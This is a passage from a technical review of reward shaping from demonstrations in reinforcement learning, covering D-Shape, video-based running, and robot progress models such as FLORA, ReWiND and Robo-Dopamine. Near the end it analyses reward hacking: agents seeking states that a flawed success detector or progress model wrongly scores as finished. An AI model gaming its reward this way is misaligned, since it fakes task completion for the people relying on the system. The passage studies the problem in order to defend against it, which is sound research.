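The two terms with g′ cancel, so the program can make up any next goal. The choice of g matters more when moves are partly random, because a goal taken from later in the same episode carries information about how the random moves turned out. Wang and colleagues say that their program only approximately meets the proof's assumptions. On a grid where 10% of moves were random, the results were similar but more variable.

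D-Shape also sets the potential to zero when an episode ends. Since its potentials are negative, this gives the agent a bonus at the end. An agent 12 squares from its current goal, for example, receives +12. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) warns that such a bonus can reward an agent for entering a dangerous terminal state. The shaping rewards still cancel over the whole episode, but an inexperienced agent may learn from the bonus first. The problem didn't arise in Wang's grids, where an episode ended only at the goal or after 500 steps.

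### Tests on open grids

The grids had sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of −1 per step. Every method used the same Q-learner with a table, and each result covers 30 runs. Wang and colleagues compared D-Shape with four alternatives:

- plain Q-learning
- Q-learning with the demonstrator's next state added to the agent's state, but no shaping
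- the Gaussian similarity potential of Brys and colleagues, without the actions and with grid distance
- a plain penalty equal to the distance from the demonstrator's next state

With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned fastest on every grid, and the plain penalty came closest to matching it. Without actions, the similarity potential is equally high everywhere on the recorded path, as Hussein's potential is, whereas D-Shape's moving goal also shows the agent which way to go.

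Most of the gain came from the shaping reward, and the rest came from relabelling. Adding the goal to the state without either of these did not improve on plain Q-learning.

Wang and colleagues then used demonstrations that went to the wrong square, up to 6 squares from the goal on the two smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. D-Shape reached the optimal return every time. The plain penalty also did, but more slowly and less consistently, and it did not stay there when they raised its weight from 1 to 25.

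This is good evidence that the guarantee holds in practice for a learner that uses a table. But the demonstrations were only mildly wrong. On the 20-by-20 grid the goal is 38 steps from the start, so even the worst recording led most of the way there. The grids also had no obstacles, so distance accurately measured the number of steps needed. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that straight-line distance can lead an agent up to a wall with the goal behind it, and cites maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt in which shortest-path distance worked better. D-Shape should have this problem less often, because its goals are usually close by while the agent stays near the recording, but the problem would return if the agent strayed to the far side of a wall.

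### An agent that is faster than its demonstrator

D-Shape matches the agent to the demonstrator by time step, so an agent that gets ahead of the demonstrator moves away from the goals D-Shape gives it. In one example, an agent in a corridor is 12 moves from the end, can move or wait, and receives a reward of −1 at each time step. The demonstrator waited for two time steps before every move and took 36 time steps in total. The table compares an agent that goes straight to the end with one that copies the demonstrator's pace.

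| Reward | Straight to the goal | Demonstrator's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −12 | −36 |
| With plain distance penalty, weight 1 | −56 | −48 |
| With D-Shape's shaping reward | −12 | −36 |

Under the plain penalty, an agent gets a higher return by dawdling. With the potential, a fast agent loses 7 on the way, because it is 7 squares ahead of its current goal just before it arrives, and regains the 7 on the last step. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent has to finish to regain what it lost, so the shaping discourages speed early in training.

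Wang and colleagues simulated slow demonstrators by repeating each recorded state three or five times, and D-Shape handled this better than the plain penalty. They also deleted states to simulate a demonstrator too fast for the agent, and D-Shape learned almost as quickly as before.

A program can also drop the clock and check only the order of events. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, present such a method, ORCA, for robots that learn from one video. It estimates the probability C(t,j) that by time t the agent has passed through the first j video frames in order:

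C(t,j) = max { C(t−1,j), C(t,j−1) × P(t,j) }

Here P(t,j) measures how closely the agent's view at time t resembles frame j. The agent can take any amount of time between frames, but it can't skip any. In ten simulated tasks, Huey and colleagues sped up the last four fifths of each video by a factor of five to ten. Agents trained with ORCA earned on average 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matches individual frames. That method assumes that the agent and the video progress at the same pace, and agents trained with it tended to spend equal time on every part of the video and often ran out of time.

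ORCA uses the score itself as the reward, so it has no guarantee of invariance. To use the score as a potential, a designer would have to add the agent's coverage of the frames to the state, much as D-Shape does with the goal. The multiplication also makes ORCA fragile. If the robot's body prevents it from matching one frame better than P = 0.1, its score cannot exceed 0.1, however well it matches the others. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable frames make the method fail.

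### Learning to run from videos

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman, 2020) uses a learner whose body clearly differs from the demonstrator's. The learner is an armless, two-legged simulated figure from a 2017 competition, with muscles at the hips, knees and ankles. Its actions are levels of muscle excitation, and its reward at every step is the distance covered minus the muscle strain. The reward is therefore dense, unlike in most work on shaping.

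They took three videos, of a cartoon character, a computer-game character and a human runner. By hand, they marked the positions of the knees and feet relative to the pelvis, four times per half step, and rescaled them to fit the model. The potential adds up a score for each body part that grows as the part gets closer to its recorded position. If dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical differences, the three versions of the score were

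1/(dx + dy), 1/√(dx² + dy²) and 1/(dx² + dy²)

The human video worked best, and so did the last formula, which is also the steepest. At a distance of 0.5 it gives 4, at 0.1 it gives 100, and at 0.01 it gives 10,000. It has no upper limit, although the invariance theorem needs a bounded potential. With the discount factor of 0.9, Müller and Kudenko's condition means that a positive potential has to rise by more than 11% in a step to earn a positive shaping reward, so an agent that holds a good match receives a negative one.

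The unshaped baseline was strong because it combined techniques from the ten best competition entries. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as the baseline, and after 24 hours it still had a significant lead. Malysheva and colleagues give the speeds as ratios, not in metres per second, but some of the top competition entries ran at about 4.5 m/s, according to Computer Vision News (2018).

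Training stopped before either agent had converged, so the lead is evidence of faster learning, not of a better final policy. Each curve averages five runs, and the team chose the video and the formula by comparing learning curves on the same task, which favours shaping a little. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found that the potential form brought only marginal gains in learning speed on another humanoid. But they compared it with ordinary shaping rewards, not with an unshaped agent, and found it much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

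To test a poor demonstrator, Malysheva and colleagues replaced the video with poses from their own baseline agent after it had trained for 12 hours. The new agent did about as well as the baseline at 12 hours, and by 20 hours its performance was more than double the demonstrator's. The bad poses did little harm, but they didn't help either. Outperforming this demonstrator is also fairly easy, because the unshaped baseline kept improving after 12 hours too.

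The paper doesn't explain how the program chooses the video frame to compare with the agent, so it is unclear how far the method escapes the timing problem. If the program matches frames by elapsed time, a runner with a quicker stride falls out of step with the video. If it takes the nearest frame, speed doesn't matter, but the agent gets no information about which pose comes next. The paper also doesn't mention setting the final potential to zero, and it cites the 1999 theorem as if that condition were unnecessary.

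### Motions the learner cannot make

The human runner in the video swings his arms, but the model has no arms, so its best leg positions may differ from his. If the video is used to define a potential, the agent loses at most some guidance, because the task reward still determines how it should run. An agent that only imitates the runner has no task reward to correct for the difference.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how well imitation works when demonstrations include movements the robot can't perform. The demonstrations were recordings of a person reaching for an object and picking it up, with some movements too fast or too steeply tilted for a four-legged robot with a gripper. A standard adversarial imitator, which learns from pairs of consecutive states,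 succeeded in 35% to 42% of simulated trials.

Their remedy uses the robot's experience to judge which movements are possible. A network learns to reconstruct the robot's movements, and recorded movements that it reconstructs badly get a low weight in training. This raised success to between 84% and 88% in simulation. On the real robot, with ten trials per setting, the method succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, compared with 10% to 20% for the standard method. But early in training, almost all movements look impossible, including ones the robot still has to learn. The same weights could remove unreachable poses from a potential, but Takebayashi and colleagues used them only for imitation.

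Another solution is to leave the demonstrator's body out of the recording. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) had a simulated robot arm push a puck into a slot and recorded only the puck's positions, as if a person had moved it by hand. The arm had already practised pushing the puck to points up to 10 cm away, and a network had learned to estimate how quickly the puck could reach each one. For every recorded position within range, the program adds this estimate to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left in the demonstration at that point, and it uses the highest total as the potential.

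The formula doesn't depend on elapsed time, so it doesn't penalize a fast agent. It also doesn't require the arm to move like a hand, because the estimate comes from the arm's own practice. However, the sum can be far from the true value. If the puck is 10 steps from the recording and the recording has 20 steps left, then with γ = 0.99 the sum is 1.72, while the true discounted value of that route is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. The potential at the goal is also 1 instead of 0, which nearly doubles the reward for arriving. Neither discrepancy changes the best policy in this task, where the only aim is to arrive soon.

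With a single recording, agents that used the potential succeeded 88% of the time on average. Agents that stored the full demonstration, including its actions, and replayed it during training succeeded 30% of the time. When the puck could start in either of two areas, with one recording for each, the figures were 95% and 47%. The demonstrations took about 100 steps and the trained agents about 30, so the agents weren't limited to the demonstrator's speed. The method works because success depends only on the puck, so the recording can leave out the body. A designer can't leave it out for running, where the body itself has to move.

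## Progress learned from five videos: robot manipulation in 2026

A puck's position shows how close it is to its slot, but no single measurement shows how well a robot has folded a T-shirt. For tasks like folding, researchers train a progress function that estimates from camera images how far the task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels come mainly from the order of the frames in successful recordings, so training the function requires no actions or task rewards.

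In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from a public collection of robot data. The network takes the video so far and a written instruction as input. For frame t of a video with T frames, it learns to output t/T, or 0 if the instruction belongs to another video. All the recordings show successes, so the team made artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. In reverse, a robot grasping a cup appears to drop it, and the labels fall accordingly. The agent's reward at each step is the score itself, plus a bonus when a human observer signals success. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%.

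In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to using elapsed time to measure progress. Flattening a T-shirt may take one movement or many, so the same flat shirt can get a label anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Their annotators marked the stages in each recording, and a program gave each stage its average share of the total time. Grabbing, moving and flattening the shirt take 5%, 5% and 25% on average, so a flat shirt always gets 0.35. One network predicts the stage and another predicts the progress within it. SARM's main use is to weight training data for behavioural cloning. A piece of a demonstration counts for more if the score rises over the next 25 actions. The resulting policy folded flat shirts in 10 of 12 trials and crumpled ones in 8 of 12. Ordinary cloning on the same data succeeded in 1 and 0 trials, and cloning weighted by ReWiND's scores succeeded in 6 and 3.

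Both networks take images as input, so a new camera angle or a box of another colour can distort their scores. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Beyond Pixels* with FLORA, which learns a potential from five demonstrations of a task and rewards the agent based on changes in that potential.

### From video to a short program

FLORA replaces the image with the motion of a few objects. A person or a detection program marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper and the lid of a box, in a reference image once for each type of task. At the start of each episode, an image-matching network finds the same objects, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses the points in coordinates centred on the objects, which removes most of the effect of colour, background and camera position.

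The potential is a short program that reads the current points and those from the first frame, and returns a potential and the current stage. For a box, it might raise the potential as the gripper approaches the lid and then as the lid turns. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier trials to decide which settings to try next, then tunes their constants, such as distance thresholds and weights. Each candidate gets a score based on three measures:

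- the share of frames where its stage matches a label from GPT-4.1
- the rank correlation between its potential and time
- the share of steps where the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is zero or positive

Three of the five demonstrations are used to tune the program's constants, and the other two to test whether it works on new recordings. The language model then receives the best programs, with their scores and plots of their potentials, and writes a revised batch. This process takes one to eight hours per task and requires no robot practice.

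The third measure addresses the penalties that shaping can give for small progress. With γ = 0.99, avoiding them entirely requires the potential to grow by at least about 1% at every step. A potential that reaches 1 after 200 steps must therefore start at no more than 0.13. V*, the discounted value of reaching the goal, grows at exactly this rate, so the measure favors potentials shaped like V*, or steeper ones, over those that simply rise linearly with time.

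Tuning the constants with Bayesian optimisation improved this measure more than revision by the language model did. In a lever-pulling task, 94% of the shaping rewards were zero or positive after the full search, compared with 91% after Bayesian optimisation alone and 67% after revision by the language model alone.

### Lifting an object and dropping it

Xu and colleagues add a second term to the shaping reward to address a problem they call potential collapse. Over N steps, ordinary shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). A robot that lifts an object but drops it at the end finishes in a low-potential state, and so does a robot that never touched the object. The two episodes have almost the same return, so the team argues that the agent can't learn that the first was a partial success.

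Their remedy records progress in a way that later failures can't erase. They divide the range of the potential into K equal levels, or milestones, and add to the state an index m, the highest milestone reached so far in the episode. Each milestone has a bonus, and Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses up to m. The full reward is

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)]

The proof of invariance has two steps. First, Φ(s) + Ψ(m) is an ordinary potential over the enlarged state (s,m), so the usual theorem applies to the enlarged task. Second, m affects neither the task reward nor the outcome of an action, so a policy that is optimal in the enlarged task is also optimal in the original one, as with the goals in D-Shape. The argument is sound for a task that never ends. When episodes end, the final value of Φ + Ψ must also be treated as zero, which FLORA's reward formula doesn't do.

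The milestones are meant to give the two failures different returns, but invariant shaping keeps them equal. The task reward is 0 for both failures, and invariant shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so two policies that never succeed must tie. If the milestones gave the failure with the dropped object a permanently higher return, they would change the ranking of policies, and the theorem would be false.

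In the never-ending version, the robot gradually loses the milestone bonus after receiving it. Suppose there are four milestones worth 0.1 each, and lifting the object raises the potential to 0.6. The robot passes two milestones and receives about 0.2. The milestone term is then (γ − 1) × 0.2 per step, or −0.002 at γ = 0.99, whether or not the robot drops the object. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these losses is exactly 0.2. If the episode ends earlier, setting the final potential to zero removes the rest of the bonus on the last step. Without that rule, the robot keeps the rest, so lifting the object earns more than doing nothing, but the guarantee no longer holds.

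A bonus that is later deducted can still help an inexperienced agent, because the agent receives it at once and loses it gradually over hundreds of steps. Xu and colleagues compared the two forms of shaping on lever pulling and peg insertion, and learning was faster and more stable with milestones. They tested only two tasks, though, and the bonuses also make the rewards larger, which by itself can affect how a neural network learns.

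The team also lists a limitation that seems less serious than they suggest. When a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying another angle. The potential falls during the withdrawal and the milestone index can't rise, so the robot is penalized for doing the right thing. They say this discourages recovery. But the robot regains the lost potential on its next approach, so under the theorem the penalty should make recovery harder to discover without making it a worse choice. The same applies to assembling a four-legged table when the demonstrations always attach the legs in one order, which gives other orders a low potential.

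### Results in simulation

The simulated tests used Meta-World, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm, and a scripted policy provided the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues chose four simple tasks and four hard ones with several stages, and trained agents with three random seeds per task. On the simple tasks, FLORA's agents succeeded 96% of the time after 100,000 steps, which is 22% better than the strongest rival. On the hard tasks, they succeeded 42% of the time after 200,000 steps, nearly double the strongest rival's rate.

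They also tested the scores without training a policy. For each task, they took ten successful runs, ten partly successful ones and ten random ones, and compared each model's ranking with the ranking by Meta-World's own dense reward. The table gives the average rank correlations for FLORA and for a version of ReWiND that they trained on its usual data plus the same task demonstrations.

| Test condition | FLORA, with time | ReWiND, with time | FLORA, ranking of runs | ReWiND, ranking of runs |
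|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Objects and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera turned by 30° | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects with new colours and sizes | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA leads in every row, but its ability to rank runs also drops when the scene changes. A correlation of 0.53 is far too low to judge failure reliably. The policy results also don't show how much of the gain comes from better scores, because ReWiND normally uses the raw score as the reward, while FLORA rewards changes in the score.

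### Tracking time and recognising failure

A progress function can follow the demonstrations almost perfectly and still be bad at recognising failure. Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a transformer, a type of neural network, trained on the same tracked points and three measures. The correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlation with the correct ranking of runs fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

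In the tests of ReWiND and SARM, each change in the table improved the system's fit to demonstrations but worsened its judgement of other runs.

| System | Change | Fit to demonstrations | Judgement of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | position information for every frame | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.71 |
| SARM | no reversed video in training | error 0.009 → 0.008 | 0.94 → 0.67 |
| FLORA | transformer instead of a program | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.60 |

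For ReWiND and FLORA, both columns show rank correlations. For SARM, the last column shows a score from −1 to 1 for how well it sorted 36 robot runs into successes, partial successes and failures.

The likely reason is that time and progress increase together in every successful recording, so a network can do well in training by estimating how long the robot has been moving. That estimate also rises in failed runs. ReWiND gives position information only to the first frame because a network that knows each frame's number can estimate progress from that number.

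Xu and colleagues' test doesn't quite establish their conclusion that a neural network can't learn the boundaries of failure from successful runs alone, and that a symbolic program is therefore necessary. ReWiND's correlation with the correct ranking was 0.82 with reversed video and 0.56 without it, so a network can learn a good deal about failure from successful recordings if the training data includes artificial failures. When the objects were in new positions, FLORA's program beat the transformer by only 0.57 to 0.52.

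A potential can correlate well with time and still be useless. In further tests on lever pulling, Xu and colleagues added noise to the demonstrator's actions. With three noisy demonstrations out of five, the ranking of runs with moved objects stayed very good, at 0.93. With all five noisy, it fell to 0.13, although the correlation with time was 1.00. It fell similarly, to 0.17, when the demonstrations were clean but came from only an eighth of the possible starting positions. Five recordings are therefore enough only if they start from varied positions and some of them are clean. A designer who checks the potential only on the demonstrations might miss the problem.

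### An hour on a real arm

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on a real Franka arm for three tasks: opening a hinged box, inserting a peg into a tight hole, and unscrewing a bulb and placing it on the table. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training.

| Task | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
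| Inserting the peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing the bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

FLORA's advantage on the first two tasks was speed, because ReWiND also succeeded every time after 40 minutes. On the bulb task, only FLORA made any progress within the hour, and it still failed in more than half of the final trials.

Xu and colleagues used demonstrations to initialise the policy as well as to learn the potential. The policy started from 5 demonstrations for the box and the peg and 20 for the bulb. The learning algorithm, RLPD, is designed to use earlier recordings alongside new experience. Starting from demonstrations doesn't explain why FLORA beat the other two rewards if all the agents had the same start, but it does mean five videos and an hour of practice aren't enough for the bulb task as a whole.

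For the last test, they changed the box task and reused the old potential without retraining it. The robot still had to practise on each new version for 30 minutes, so only the reward carried over directly.

| Change to the box task | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by almost 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
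| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

This is the strongest evidence for FLORA's approach. ReWiND had learned the original task well enough to train a perfect policy in 40 minutes, but a shift of 10 cm made its reward useless. The new boxes had the same kind of hinge as the old one, so the motion the program measures hadn't changed. However, the potential becomes unreliable when something blocks the camera's view of the tracked objects.

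Xu and colleagues compare their five demonstrations with the more than 200 hours that they say SARM needs to fold T-shirts. The comparison is misleading because those 200 hours were training data for SARM's policy, while its progress function came from 700 annotated recordings. That is still many more than five, but folding cloth is also much harder to describe with a few tracked points than opening a lid.

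### Paying the score or paying its change

A progress function can reward an agent in several ways, and the choice matters most when the last step of a task is risky. Suppose a robot is holding a part just above its slot, at a score of 0.9. It can stay there forever or try to insert the part. With probability p the attempt succeeds, which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode at a score of 1. Otherwise the part falls out of reach and the score stays at 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

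| Reward for progress | Hold forever | Try | Trying is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 90 | 2p | never |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 2p − 0.9 | p > 0.45 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with final potential 0 | −0.9 | p − 0.9 | p > 0 |

Only the last row matches the task reward, which favours trying whenever there is any chance of success. In the first row, the task reward would have to exceed 89 to make finishing worthwhile, even if the insertion never failed. ReWiND uses this form, so it depends on a large enough success bonus. A time limit also helps, because with 50 steps left, holding is worth about 36 instead of 90.

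Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue against the undiscounted difference in the second row because it rewards a robot for stopping at a nearly finished state, and they use the discounted form instead. In an ablation on three real tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with the discounted form and 41.3% without it, and the agents without it stopped at states that were only good enough. The paper doesn't say which reward replaced the discounted form in this test, but its argument suggests the undiscounted difference, in which case the two rewards may have differed only by the factor γ.

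Their progress function learns from a much larger dataset than FLORA's, about 3,400 hours of video from robots, simulations and people. It compares two moments of a task and predicts a "hop", the change in progress as a fraction of the progress remaining, or of the progress already made if progress fell. At a progress of 0.6, a hop of 0.5 leads to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a hop of −0.5 leads to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding up hops therefore never takes the estimate outside the range from 0 to 1. The final potential averages this running estimate with two others, which compare the current images with the start and with the goal.

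Tan and colleagues adapted the model to each new task with one demonstration and reached an average success rate of 95.2% on eight real tasks, compared with 68.0% for a method with a sparse reward. In simulation the final rates were almost equal, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with the sparse reward, but the shaped agents needed 395 episodes to get close to their final success rate and the sparse-reward agents needed 560. In theory, potential-based shaping speeds up learning without changing the final result, so the simulated result fits the theory better than the real one does. The sparse-reward method may not have trained long enough on the real robots to reach the same success rate.

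The running estimate departs slightly from the theorem because it depends on the previous estimate as well as the current images, so the same scene can have different potentials in two episodes. The terms still cancel along each episode, but an agent that observes only the scene can get different rewards for the same step, and its observations don't explain the difference. FLORA avoids this problem by including the milestone index in the state.

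Müller and Kudenko also chose the discounted form for their 2026 system, which needs no demonstrations. A vision-language model chooses between two images, and a network learns from these choices to give each image a score x, such that the model prefers the first image with probability exp(x₁)/[exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)]. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, learned its score in almost the same way but used it directly as the reward, so wrong choices could change what the agent was trying to achieve. Müller and Kudenko use the score as a potential, so wrong choices should only slow learning, and they could therefore use a smaller, less accurate vision-language model. They also follow the rule for final states, which the reward formulas of FLORA and Robo-Dopamine leave out.

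That omission can bring back the reluctance to finish. Suppose 50 steps remain in the example with the part and the slot, the learning program treats the time limit as the end of the task, and the robot keeps its final potential. Ignoring the milestones, holding the part is then worth −0.36 and trying is worth 1.99p − 0.9, so the robot should try only if p is above about 0.27. If the program includes the value of the next state when time runs out, as Wu's did, the omission does little harm because it only makes success worth more.

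In *SARM2*, the successor to SARM, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reverse the sign of the score. They train a network to predict the remaining share of the task as a negative number, from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. They describe its output as a dense reward for every step and combine it with a sparse reward for success. If the agent receives such a score directly, holding still brings a negative reward at every step, so the agent has no reason to linger. It might instead look for a quick way to end the episode, including by failing.

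SARM2 worked well on two real tasks, folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. All the agents in the comparison started from the same policy, which folded flat shorts in 7 of 12 trials, folded crumpled shorts in 4 of 12 and cleaned the whiteboard in 10 of 20. After three rounds of practice with SARM2's reward, the figures were 12, 8 and 18. With a sparse reward they were 7, 2 and 11, so practice made the robot worse at folding crumpled shorts. With Robometer, a much larger general-purpose progress model that the team had adapted to the same tasks, they were 10, 5 and 13. Without this adaptation, Robometer tended to give scores close to 1 early in a task. These results suggest that a good progress score can beat a bad one even when it is used in the wrong form, though they don't show how SARM2 would have done with a difference of potentials.

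### The success signal

FLORA can rule out reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing the task, only when the hacking exploits the potential, and only if the program handles final states correctly. This is narrower than Xu and colleagues' claim that its guarantee eliminates reward hacking "by construction". Shaping leaves the optimal policy for the task reward unchanged, and on the real arm the task reward comes from a classifier that detects success. If the classifier labels a half-open box as a success, then leaving the box half open can be an optimal policy, and perfect shaping will preserve it. The guarantee is still useful, because a potential has to assign a value to every state, while the classifier only has to recognise the last one.

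Robo-Dopamine has less protection because the progress model also decides when the task is finished. The agent receives the task reward of 1 as soon as the estimated progress reaches 0.95. Any state that the model wrongly scores above this threshold counts as a success, so an error in the potential can also make the task reward wrong. In a separate test, the model classified 92.8% of 180 recorded runs correctly by outcome, which is better than the alternatives tested but still about one mistake in every 14 runs. A learning agent would also tend to seek out states that the model wrongly judges successful, because they earn reward.

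Tan and colleagues recognise this risk and offer an optional check that compares the estimate based on the start with the one based on the goal. If the two disagree strongly, as they tend to do in unfamiliar states, the program largely ignores the new estimate and keeps the old one. This should catch many errors, but not those where both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues considered using a threshold for ReWiND too, but decided against it because the range of scores varies between new tasks. They had a person signal success instead, since someone had to reset the scene after each attempt anyway. The T-shirt experiments suggest this was wise. In one failed run, the robot crumpled an almost folded shirt and put it in the corner where finished shirts go, and the version of ReWiND trained for that task gave the result a high score. If that score had also determined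 when the task was finished, putting an unfolded shirt in the corner could have become the best policy.

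## How the demonstrator's errors reach the learner

A potential built from a fallible demonstrator contains that demonstrator's mistakes. Whether those mistakes appear in the agent's behaviour depends on the method, and researchers have tested this far more thoroughly for some methods than for others.

| Method | What the potential measures | Data it needs | Invariance as written | Test with poor demonstrations |
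|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (Brys and colleagues) | Closeness to a recorded state with the same action | States, actions | Not with the shaping reward, which lacks the action correction; yes with starting values alone, if the table converges | Four Mario players, 962 to 2,619 points |
| Static IRL (Suay and colleagues) | Recovered reward of the current state | States, chosen features | Only if the final potential is zero, which the paper leaves out | Ten deliberately imperfect maze runs |
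| Dynamic IRL (Suay and colleagues) | Future total of the recovered reward | States, chosen features | No, the action correction is missing | The same maze runs; others tried bad handwritten advice |
| Action prediction (Hussein and colleagues) | Familiarity of the image | Images, actions | No, the last shaping reward is missing | None, the demonstrator was optimal |
| Density or discriminator (Wu and colleagues) | Likeness to demonstrated pairs | States, actions | Yes, given an accurate critic and actor | Slow and misleading runs |
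| Shortened horizon (Cheng and colleagues) | The demonstrator's expected return | States, task rewards | No, the shorter horizon changes the task | 50 saved policies, from poor to good |
| D-Shape (Wang and colleagues) | Distance to the demonstrator's next state | States | Yes, approximately | Runs that ended up to 12 squares from the goal |
| Running from video (Malysheva and colleagues) | Match between body positions | Video with marked joints | Unclear, the paper doesn't mention the final potential | Poses from a half-trained agent |
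| ReWiND (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of the task completed | Video, instructions | No, the agent receives the score itself | No poor demonstrators; reversed video stands in for failures |
| FLORA (Xu and colleagues) | Progress of tracked objects | Five videos | Not when episodes end, because the final potential remains | Noise in up to five of the five recordings |

Most of these tests were mild, because nearly all the demonstrators were trying to do the task, even if they were slow, noisy or slightly off target. A "yes" in the fourth column applies only to the policy the agent would reach with unlimited training.

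### Running out of training time

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-route world always took the long way. The start S and the five states along that route have a potential of 1, and all other states have 0. With γ = 0.9, the first step of the long route earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the first step of the short route earns 0 − 1 = −1. With enough training, the shaped values at S settle at −0.41 for the long route and −0.19 for the short one. The short route still has the higher value, so the guarantee holds.

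Now take a one-step Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 and initial values of zero. Each trip moves the goal reward back by only one state:

| Trip along the short route | Value at S | Value at the first state | Value at the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.9 | 1 |

The short route looks very bad until the agent starts down it for the third time. The long route's value falls from −0.1 to −0.41 over five trips, staying well above −1. An agent that always picks the route with the higher value would try the short route once and not take it again.

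An agent misled by a bad potential can still recover through random exploration. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it takes the short route in about one episode in 20, so the two further trips it needs take about 40 episodes. An unshaped agent that breaks ties at random has a positive value for one of the routes within eight episodes, and in about 86% of runs that route is the short one. The bad potential therefore makes learning several times slower, even in a world with a single decision.

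The delay grows with the length of the route. If the short route has 50 steps and the demonstrated one 100, with γ = 0.99, the same learner needs 49 more exploratory trips, or about 980 episodes. This assumes that the learner can't turn back. In open space, stepping back onto the demonstrated path earns 0.9 at once, so after discovering this the learner has to take each step of the new route by chance. With four actions, it takes any particular random step with probability 0.025. Three such steps in a row happen once in 64,000 attempts, and ten in a row practically never.

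Methods that pass a reward back along the whole route need fewer trips to learn the route's value. An agent that learns from complete returns would value the short route at −0.19 after one trip, but learning this way doesn't make the agent any more likely to take that trip.

### Recordings that cover too little

The short route in this example does badly because the demonstrator never took it. Similarly, a reward model trained on successful recordings has no data on how to score a spilled drink or a collision, and such events often happen during what otherwise looks like progress.

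Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how often three robot reward models ranked pairs of robot runs the same way as human judges. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to estimate progress. Their rankings matched the human ones 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tool use. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

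In one of the researchers' own recordings, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high rewards. The hands had reached the lid and the lid was approaching the table, as in successful recordings.

### Demonstrators who disagree

Several reasonable demonstrators can together produce a confusing potential function. Suay and colleagues suspected this was why their similarity agent stalled in Mario. The problem is worse when the demonstrators differ in skill, because many methods treat the majority as correct.

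Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, trained simulated robots on data from six demonstrators. On average, half of the data was optimal. A robust imitation method built for noisy demonstrations assumes that most of the data is good. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 102, while plain behavioural cloning scored 1,342. Unlike these methods, a shaped agent has a task reward to correct it, but a potential that mostly reflects poor demonstrators would still slow its learning.

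### Terms missing from the algorithm

A programming omission can turn a temporary preference into a permanent one. Without the action correction, a fixed action potential steers the agent away from what the demonstrator did, which does the most damage when the demonstration is good. A leftover final potential usually makes the agent keep the demonstrator's habits instead.

Fading the guidance brings another chance of error. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the shaping reward by a falling weight w breaks the cancellation. If the weight changes from wₖ to wₖ₊₁ between two steps, the sum keeps an extra γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′), a small bonus for being in a high-potential state while the weight falls. The correct form attaches the weight to each potential separately:

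γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

Bonuses outside the potential form don't cancel this way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that even a one-time bonus, which can't accumulate, can change which run is best. In the two-route world, a bonus of 0.1 for entering the first demonstrated state would leave the short route ahead, but a bonus of 0.3 would not.

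### A task reward that is wrong

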